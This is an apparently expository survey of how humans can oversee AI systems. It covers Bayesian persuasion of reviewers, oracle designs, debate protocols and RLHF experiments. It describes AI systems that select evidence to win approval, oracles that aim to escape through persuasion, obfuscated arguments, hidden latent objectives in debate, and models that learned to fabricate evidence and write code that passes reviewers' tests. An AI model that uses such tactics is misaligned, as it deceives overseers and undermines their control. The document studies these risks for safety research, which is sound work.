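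The same can happen with code. Suppose 30% of an agent's changes are sound, and a reviewer approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be sound. The agent writes tests that all of the sound changes and 3/7 of the faulty ones pass, and it reports the results truthfully. Out of 1,000 changes, she approves the 600 that pass, half of which are faulty. She judges 700 changes correctly, the same number as if she had ignored the tests and rejected everything. The tests gave her 0.28 bits of information per change but did not make her decisions more accurate overall.

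She is no worse off either, because she could always have ignored the report. The reviewer in the 21.7% example, by contrast, kept applying a standard that no longer worked. A reviewer who understands how the system selects its evidence may not benefit from it, but only one who misunderstands the selection ends up worse off than with no evidence.

A stricter approval standard reduces the number of faulty changes an agent can get approved. If a share p of the changes is sound and the reviewer approves only when she thinks a change is sound with probability t or more, with t above p, the agent can get at most a share p/t of its changes approved. With 300 sound changes and t at 90%, that is 333 approvals, 33 of them faulty. This limit holds only if the reviewer keeps to her standard. If she approves at 60% when a deadline is close, the agent can aim for 60%.

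*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to a person who judges many claims at once. An AI knows which claims are true and wants her to accept as many as possible, while she wants to judge as many as possible correctly. If the claims are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves her with the same expected score as having no AI at all. If they are related, what the AI discloses about one claim may reveal something about another, and she can gain up to half of the points she would otherwise have missed. For example, if she would have judged seven of ten claims correctly on average without the AI, she could average at most 8.5 with it, though this limit does not guarantee any improvement.

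All these results assume that the receiver can list the possible states of the world and update her beliefs perfectly. The economist Tadepalli, who applied Bayesian persuasion to AI in a forum post, expects that defining these states will be practically impossible in most cases. Real reviewers will therefore probably do worse than the judge.

### Short messages and limited attention

One possible defence is to restrict how much the system can tell the reviewer. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2019) calculated the effect of such a limit. In their example, a firm presents projects to investors, and half of the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 from a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With one yes-or-no message per project, the firm can get 57.1% of its projects approved.

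Now the investors allow only half as many messages as there are projects. If the firm presented half of its projects and said nothing about the rest, it would get 28.6% of all its projects approved. Sending one message per pair of projects raises this to 33.3%, and encoding a large number of projects together can bring it close to 51.9%. With that last method, halving the number of messages reduces the firm's approvals by only about a tenth. One in eight approved projects is bad with or without the limit, so most of the lost approvals are of good projects. About a tenth of the rejected projects are now good, whereas none were before.

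Limited attention works differently, because the reader decides how much to take in. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) models a reader who needs effort to read a report and acts on her prior belief if she doesn't read it. The sender therefore has to make the report worth reading. Under some conditions, the best report gives the exact quality of poor options and lumps the good ones together, and the sender reveals more when paying attention takes a little effort than when it takes none.

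That is encouraging only if reviewers reject unread reports by default. If a busy reviewer approves what she hasn't read, the system benefits from reports that are too long or too dull to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop examining them closely. They warn of a feedback loop in which training counts tired overseers' approvals as successes, and the agent learns to produce output that discourages scrutiny.

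### When the reviewer doesn't know the policy

The prosecutor can't change his investigation after the judge has learned what it is. An AI model with fixed weights is committed to a policy in a similar way, but nobody can simply read that policy off the weights, so a reviewer has to infer it from what the model does.

A reviewer may see only totals. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the receiver sees how often the sender gives each message but not which cases get it, so the sender can switch undetected to any other policy with the same totals. For example, a dashboard showing that 60% of changes pass the agent's tests looks the same whether that 60% includes all of the sound changes or none of them.

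Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, suppose that the announced policy applies only with some probability, which the receiver knows, and that otherwise the sender picks the message freely. In their model, the agent with 30% sound changes can still get 60% of its changes approved as long as the announced tests decide the report at least 4/7 of the time (about 57%), because it can announce stricter tests to make up for the reviewer's doubt. Below that threshold, a passing report can't bring the reviewer to 50% confidence whatever tests the agent announces, so she rejects everything.

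With more than two possible decisions, distrust can even benefit the receiver. In Lipnowski and colleagues' example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. If the bank always resists political pressure, the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as without a report. If the bank resists only two-thirds of the time, the head of state has to commission a fully revealing report to make good news believable enough, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank resists any less often, the expected profit drops back to 1/4. The firm benefits because it knows how likely the bank is to resist pressure, and reviewers of AI systems rarely have a comparable number.

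The sender may also lack information. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, imagines a new prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. If the court convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the share of guilty defendants must be between 20% and 70%. An AI system could learn something comparable from its own approval rate, so a crude model of the reviewer may be enough to begin persuading them.

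### Competing systems

A reviewer could also consult several systems with different interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks several AI models which drug to prescribe. Each model's preferences reflect the patient's interests but also favour its sponsor's drugs. Since every drug has one manufacturer, averaging the models' preferences cancels these biases and leaves the doctor's own goal. Collina and colleagues prove that in such a case, if a perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best decision, she also reaches it in every equilibrium among the biased models. The more general result requires her preferences to lie close to some weighted combination of theirs.

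To test how easily such combinations arise, they used 100 rewordings of one prompt to create 100 slightly different AI judges of ethical scenarios. Some combination of these judges matched the original much better than any single judge did. But rewording a prompt produces errors that differ from judge to judge. If the same raters trained every model to sound confident, no weighting of the models would remove the bias they share.

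Competition can also make up for a lack of attention. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) models two sellers who decide how much to reveal about their products and a buyer who must choose one. If reading takes enough effort, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer learns as much as she would have chosen to learn had she controlled both sellers' disclosures. She then wants to study only one product closely, so if one seller holds information back, she can study the other's product instead. When reading takes little or no effort, full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium. The result concerns a choice between two rivals and may not apply to accepting or rejecting a single system's work.

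### Oracles with less to gain

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from more pessimistic assumptions about oracles, which are AI systems that can act only by answering questions. They assume that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and can give at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. They propose two designs that should be safe even under these assumptions.

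The low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. A choice among 8 answers carries at most 3 bits, which is too little to argue a case. But 100 such questions carry up to 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text. The oracle must therefore maximize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

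Using several oracles can bring back the same danger. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can only judge the halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

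A short list also doesn't make every choice on it harmless. If the oracle picks which of eight research projects to fund, its 3-bit answer determines where the money goes. People can grade the choice by funding a random project from the list as well and comparing the two after a year, but that rewards the oracle for picking a project that looks good by then. Some predictions come true because the oracle made them, as when it names a share that will rise and investors then buy it.

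The counterfactual oracle may give long answers, but it gets no reward for answers that people read. Usually, the system shuts down with zero reward, and people see the answer only afterwards. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle has no advance information about which case it is in, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

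Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with forecasts of company profits. If people see a forecast, the actual profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, since the profit would then be 10.5. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, which is wrong if people read the forecast, but its reward gives it no incentive to raise the number.

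These restrictions make the oracles less useful. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. They can't discuss the answer with the oracle, and the automatic scoring has to be impossible to manipulate. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two oracles, and the comments on his post, *Contest*, contain further objections. One commenter suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict a message that people would write a week later, but then warned that if a hostile AI took over during that week, an accurate prediction would be whatever message that AI wanted people to read. Others replied that the hostile AI would have to care about influencing a world other than its own, and that people could stop using oracles for a while after each hidden answer.

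Both designs remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate, but another commenter objects that training doesn't necessarily produce a system that follows the incentives its designers intended. The commenter wanted an argument about which systems training will select. This seems to be the most serious objection, since training can favour manipulative answers even if the system isn't trying to escape. The counterfactual design addresses that part of the problem because human approval never enters the reward, but the low-bandwidth design doesn't if people grade its answers by their own impression.

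### Outputs too powerful to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, argues that human review will fail where it matters most, on outputs powerful enough to settle the fate of AI development. An example is a plan that stops anyone from ever building a dangerous system. People would need an AI for this only because they can't find such a plan themselves, so the plan must rely on things they don't know. They would need the same knowledge to trace the plan's effects through the world and judge whether it is safe. If they could foresee all the effects, the system would be weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that no output this powerful would be safe to use, even after people had checked it.

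He compares this with showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the design were correct, they wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. He argues that people understand the human mind about as poorly, so they should expect a much more capable system to persuade them in ways they couldn't recognise even while watching.

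Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with people being able to check a sudoku or a proof, because the rules are fixed and the checker knows all of them, which is not true of a plan's effects on the world. The argument is weaker where it assumes that checking a plan requires foreseeing every effect. An engineer can approve a bridge without predicting all its effects, as long as she knows which failures to rule out. But she can assume that the designer wasn't looking for a failure she had never heard of, while Yudkowsky's argument is about a designer that might be looking for one.

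Some readers replied that the decisive output could be one that people can check, such as a textbook on how to build safe AI. They argued that a system somewhat more capable than the best mathematicians could write it, and experts could verify its proofs. One of them added that people evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would surpass them at mathematics long before it could deceive them. Others doubted this because people fall for crude deception every day. They also argued that most of the work of making AI safe is finding the right question and concepts, and that a valid proof can't show that its assumptions describe the real system.

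The same readers suggested resetting the system and asking it for several textbooks, each written without knowledge of the others. To get a flaw past the experts, every copy of the system would have to hide the same flaw without communicating. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to manage this by reasoning about what the others will do. Copies might also share a flaw without such reasoning, because they have the same training and therefore make many of the same mistakes. Suppose each textbook has a 10% chance of containing a particular flaw. Three independent textbooks would all contain it one time in 1,000, but if the flaw comes from shared training, all three would contain it one time in ten, and comparing them would not reveal it.

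## How a weak judge can check a strong system through proofs and debate

In most models of persuasion, the system sends a message and the reviewer decides what to conclude from it. Reviewers can also ask questions, and they learn much more if the system can't predict the questions. Researchers can work out how much more using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

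### Interactive proofs

*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives an example in which Marla claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in which cup. She then tastes both and says which is which. They repeat this 50 times. If Marla is guessing, her chance of getting all 50 right is about one in a quadrillion. Arthur can check her answers without being able to taste the difference himself, because he knows what he poured.

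In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power takes Marla's place, and a verifier with limited time takes Arthur's. The prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement at least two-thirds of the time, and no prover may convince it of a false one more than a third of the time. Repeating the proof enough times and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error as small as needed.

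Suppose the statement is that two networks of numbered points are different, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. If they were the same, the prover could supply the renumbering as a certificate, but there is no obvious certificate that they are different. Instead, the verifier picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its numbers and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks are different. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right in 20 rounds out of 20 is about one in a million.

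The verifier's questions have to be random. If the prover could predict them all, it could write down the whole conversation in advance, which would be an ordinary certificate. Interactive proofs would then cover only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With random questions, they cover PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, however long it takes. Working out who wins a board game under perfect play is in PSPACE if the number of moves is limited, even though trying every line of play might take longer than the age of the universe.

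This result requires an exact definition of a right answer, which the verifier can analyze mathematically. Human judgment has no such definition. A developer can ask people to judge individual cases but can't look up the rule they follow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the theorem about PSPACE is false for computations that consult such a black box. The paper avoids the problem by having two provers compete.

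### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The verdict serves as the training reward, with one system's gain equal to the other's loss. Developers can later use the trained system's answers without holding a debate each time.

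"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first system then switched to Hawaii, it would lose, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

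A complete case for an answer would be a huge tree containing every objection and every reply. The judge in the holiday debate sees only one path through that tree. If both systems play as well as possible, each picks its best objection at every turn, so that path gives the same result as the whole tree would.

Suppose two systems are asked how many prime numbers there are below a million. The right answer is 78,498, but one system answers 78,499. It must then give the number of primes below 500,000 and the number above, and the judge checks that the two add up to its total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and the opponent identifies which. The first system must then split that range in the same way, and the process repeats. After about 20 splits, the systems disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. She has to do only about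 20 additions and one primality test, while a direct count would take a million tests.

A judge limited to quick calculations can check answers to problems in NP when the answering system has no opponent. Most computer scientists believe that allowing an opponent to object extends this to harder problems, and that allowing a reply to the objection extends it further. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, ideal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all such problems. The theorem shows that the judge's limited ability need not limit debate. Whether debate works with people depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They regard this as a question for experiments.

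Their small experiment shows why each side should commit to an answer early. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, it sided with the right one 88.9% of the time. The figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance, because it could then change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed.

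### Cross-examination on a circuit

A debater using ordinary language can say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a remedy called cross-examination, developed at OpenAI in 2019. Whenever a system makes a statement, the developers save a copy of the system. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of the debate after it was saved. The system therefore has to settle the details of its argument in advance or risk contradicting itself.

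Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study an exact version of this, where the question is what a circuit outputs for a given input. A circuit consists of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate produces 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate produces 1 if at least one input is 1.

For example, a circuit might have three gates and the input 1, 1, 0, 1. Gate A computes 1 AND 1, which is 1. Gate B computes 0 OR 1, which is 1. Gate C computes A AND B and gives the output, 1. A system, the defender, claims that the output is 0. It has to write down a value for every gate, so it might write 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. The value for C follows from the other two, but the value for B is wrong, because 0 OR 1 is 1. An opposing system, the challenger, points to gate B. The judge reads the claimed value of B and its two inputs, sees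 that they don't match, and rules for the challenger.

The defender could have put the false value at a different gate, but it needed at least one, because the output would be right if every gate's value followed from its inputs. If the claim is true, the defender can write the true values, and the challenger has no error to point to.

The number of bits the judge has to read grows very slowly with the size of the circuit. With 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, she reads at most 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate the challenger means, one gives its claimed value and two give its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the limit is log₂ s + 3, so doubling the size adds one bit.

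The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. If a longer debate ends with a calculation for the judge, the defender can write it out and the challenger can point to one step for the judge to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can settle through debate by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length. So for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read very little.

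The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. Each bit she reads can at most double the number of places where she might look next. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, she must be able to look at any of them, which requires at least log₂ n reads, or 20 for an input of about a million bits. A judge who picks her reads at random and accepts an error rate of up to one in three still needs log₂ n − 3 reads, or 17 for the same input.

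The paper's conclusion gives around 20 reads for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is, but that figure is the minimum. If the judge's calculation takes n³ gates, the formula gives 63 reads, which is still tiny. Nobody knows whether any easy problem needs much more than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 reads would show that the problem requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the highest such lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

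This measures only how much the judge has to read. The defender still has to write down a million values, and the theorem assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power.

### When the debaters have limits too

Real systems have limited computing power, so a debate protocol is of no use if the honest side needs unlimited power to win. The 2024 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes this requirement. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest side can win with about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. In their example, a language model drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Developers could train the model by showing a human rater the same small number of sentences whether a contract has ten pages or a thousand.

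A fixed number of answers can still be large. People may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the judge collects many answers to settle a challenge. In the version of the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, this takes roughly 20 million answers, even if small errors in the individual steps don't add up to a larger one at the end. Proofs often use constants larger than necessary, so far fewer answers might be enough in practice.

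The larger drawback is that one side has to write out the complete argument, in steps that people could check if they had enough time. For a code change, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The two systems can no longer go straight to the disputed point and leave the rest unwritten, which was much of the appeal of debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

The challenger can go straight to the disputed point only if it knows where the error is. In the debate about primes, it had to know at every split which half of the range the other system had miscounted. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know contains an error, but neither side can find it. They called these obfuscated arguments.

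Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and the example assumes that neither debater can find them. Suppose the dishonest system claims that the number is prime and supports this with two subclaims: the number has no prime factor below some value X, and it has none above X. The honest system knows that at least one of these is false. It can't tell which, because if it could do so for every value of X, it could find the factors.

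The dishonest system can keep splitting the ranges. After ten splits there are 1,024 of them, and only one or two contain a factor. A judge who checks a range at random finds the error about once in 500 attempts at best, and each further split halves her chances.

An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as a dishonest one. The proof that the quick test works may also be long, and the dishonest system can say that the proof contains an error without knowing where. Every step she checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one, so she would have to check a large part of both to tell them apart.

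Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest system could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. They were more worried about arguments in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had used in debates between people. One reader suggested holding a second debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step but doubted it would always work. After years of solving similar problems, an expert may distrust an argument only because it feels messy, and that feeling is hard to justify step by step to a layperson.

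Debate can settle far fewer problems when the debaters have limited computing power. With unlimited debaters, it could settle any problem in PSPACE, and with cross-examination an even larger class. With limited debaters, Barnes and Christiano trust only conclusions in a class called MA, where the prover writes out a complete certificate and the verifier checks it with the help of coin tosses. MA is much closer to NP than PSPACE is, and it is roughly what the 2024 protocol delivers. It leaves out much of what experts know, because they are justified in being 90% confident of many things for which they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson can check.

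### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement to find the error. One system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. The prover gains or loses in proportion to the estimator's error, depending on whether it named the right direction.

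Suppose there are ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each one a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. It can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is, which it doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

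The prover is also rewarded at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's own assessment. For RSA-2048, the estimator can run the quick test too, so a prover that answers "prime" earns no reward at this step either. In general, the estimator may start with less information than the prover. The proof shows that the estimator can adjust its estimates in response to the prover's strategy until the prover can no longer beat them by more than a small margin on average.

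The drawback is that some sound arguments lose. Suppose an honest prover gives a proof with 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent with rejecting the conclusion, but each is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover has almost no error to point to.

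An argument avoids this if it is stable. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε. The 1,000-step proof has ρ = 1,000. By contrast, ρ is about 4 for the claim that most of the 99 papers on a drug find that it works, when 66 of them do. To overturn that claim, an estimator has to cast doubt on at least 17 of the 66, so it has to give at least one of them a probability of about 75% or lower, which is an error large enough for the prover to exploit.

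A dishonest prover still can't win with an unstable argument. Instability raises the false rejection rate without making the protocol accept more false conclusions, which is the preferable error for a team worried about harmful approvals. But an honest prover has to find a stable argument, and some true claims may not have one. A program in which any one of 2,000 lines could open a security hole looks like a hard case, unless the prover can add overlapping tests so that no single piece of evidence is decisive.

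The method also requires a lot of computation. The proof's bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so q has to stay small. The reward that the theorem guarantees for an honest, correct prover shrinks with every level of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256 of the largest reward available in the last round, and the estimator's remaining errors have to be small enough not to outweigh it.

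The protocol dates from 2025. Its main theorem contained an error because the first definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. Two of the three also led the work on a better protocol.

### A simpler protocol, and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the defender again divides its claim into subclaims, but must also say which of them are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, the defender loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

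Suppose the defender says that 66 of the 99 papers on the drug support it. If most of the papers don't support the drug, at most 49 do, so the defender has misreported at least 17 of the 66. The challenger can check one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false report, without knowing which ones are false. If the defender had said 50 papers instead of 66, one false report would be enough to overturn the majority, and the challenger might have had to check all 50 to find it. If the limit on ρ is 4, the protocol doesn't allow the defender to rely on a majority that small.

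When the papers' own claims have to be divided in the same way, the challenger has to be lucky at every level. With d levels, its chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions raise it to 95%. The full tree, with 99 subclaims at every level, would have almost a million endpoints.

Li and colleagues improve on the prover-estimator protocol in two further ways. First, their guarantee against false answers holds for every question, while the earlier one holds on average over many questions and could fail on a few. Second, following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. In the earlier protocol, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, so the estimator has to find it after the prover's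 strategy is fixed.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs a number of judgments proportional to ρᵈ, including those the debaters simulate. Interactive proofs get past such limits by using the formula inside the box. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, since it would require something like reading the code behind people's judgments. Debate therefore seems likely to remain a method for arguments that still hold despite a few errors, unless someone finds a useful structure in how people judge.

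### What the theorems assume

The judge has to be right about the small question that remains at the end of a debate, and the debaters choose which question that is. Suppose she misjudges one step in 1,000. An argument with a million steps then contains about 1,000 that she would get wrong, and a dishonest system that knows her weaknesses can steer the debate to one of them. Her average accuracy of 99.9% is therefore a poor guide to how often she would be right in such a debate.

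A judge may also refuse to give up a false belief, which particularly worries Irving and colleagues. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges or selecting people who are good at judging arguments. A vote can't correct a false belief that most of the judges share, and experiments are needed to measure how often real judges go wrong in this way.

Small questions may not always be easy. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the last step may use words that the judge has never seen. She can sometimes check that step anyway. For example, if she accepts that every blip has exactly one blop, and that there is exactly one blip, she can conclude that exactly one blop belongs to a blip. Irving and colleagues give a similar example from abstract algebra and admit that readers may find it uncomfortable. Someone might slip in a statement that only looks like a valid inference.

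The theorems also assume that the debaters can isolate steps and that the judge can evaluate each one separately. This is doubtful when many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case, because refuting one piece proves little. The assumption also fails for some predictions. Suppose a system simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. Each toss is plausible by itself, so a challenger that may only point to a single toss can't object. A challenger allowed to cite the overall pattern could, but Irving and colleagues doubt that every misleading simulation has such a visible flaw.

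The judge also needs evidence that neither side can fake. For example, two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

Most of the theorems also assume ideal play, or at least an honest side that follows the right strategy, and training might not produce either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, then lose the ability to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and one of them starts winning with lies again. Debate also requires opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger system could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Two copies of the same system are evenly matched, but they may share blind spots.

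Checking a system can be much harder without an opponent or other access to the system's workings. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that in some settings no efficient filter can distinguish a system's harmful outputs from its harmless ones.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

A judge can reach the right verdict and still pick up other beliefs from the winning system's choice of arguments. Suppose two systems debate whether the programmer's 2,000-line change is safe, and it is. The system defending the change could win with a true argument about the tests, or with an equally true one that the change repairs a colleague's careless work. The second argument would also lower the judge's opinion of the colleague, though the debate was only about whether the change is safe.

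*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyzes this freedom mathematically. A system's task objective is to win, but it may also have a latent objective, which is to affect the judge in some other way. If many honest arguments win, the system can choose among them by their other effects and still win, and rules that reward only the verdict do not discourage this.

The paper measures the effect in a debate where the defender has to estimate a probability at every step. Because human judgments vary, the judge must tolerate small inaccuracies, and within that tolerance the defender can choose whether its estimates lean high or low. The mutual information between the transcript and some unrelated question can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the size of the lean, until the transcript reveals everything there is to know about that question. The defender can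 therefore influence what the judge learns with almost no change in its chance of winning, but it loses if it leans so far that the challenger can prove an error.

A partial remedy is to let the challenger object to a consistent bias in the estimates across several rounds, instead of to one estimate at a time. This takes more work from the judge and narrows the range but doesn't eliminate it. It also addresses only this way of passing on information, so a defender could still win with the argument about the careless colleague. The mathematics measures what someone could work out from the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it, so it doesn't show how much people would be swayed.

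## Experiments on models trained to win human approval

Raters in ordinary RLHF have no opposing system to point out errors in an answer. If the selection argument is right, training on their approval should make wrong answers harder to catch. Researchers can test this by checking whether accuracy rises along with approval.

### Sycophancy

Early research focused on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If a programmer says she suspects a bug is in the database, a sycophantic model agrees even when the bug is in the login code. A rater who shares her suspicion will probably score that answer highly, and training on such scores makes the model agree more often.

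Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained to be helpful had become more sycophantic, and that people sometimes approve flawed sycophantic answers. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that Sharma's team tested whether a model could mislead people by instructing it to do so. A model that misleads reviewers on request may not do so unprompted, and Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training for approval teaches a model to mislead them without being asked.

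### Reviewers' accuracy before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF and had people check answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for it. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

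For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated reviewers in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between reviewers.

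| | Reading, argument ratings | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. The paper's abstract gives the increase in false acceptances as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and both relative increases are about 60%. When the reward was based on argument ratings, reviewers became less accurate than random guessing.

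Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This matters because an improved model's remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, where errors are harder to catch anyway. Reduced reviewer effort doesn't explain the result either. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

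After training, the reading model still invented evidence, but the evidence was now relevant to its answer and often included statistics. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of a reviewer's three to five tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after training passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The one written before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. Code written after training tended to be more tangled, so reviewers had to rely on tests, which the training reward had imitated.

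As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were right, and had people check their answers to 160 of the questions. The models' accuracy went up, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than before. They concluded that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Their probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

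### The re-examination

Wen and colleagues presented this work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In 2026 the same conference accepted a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They wanted to build on the experiment, so they first reran the reading task with the original code. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. This made them suspicious, so they checked the code.

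They found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged the truncated text insufficient to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward model was given none of the story. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, which left training with little to reward except arguments that sounded good.

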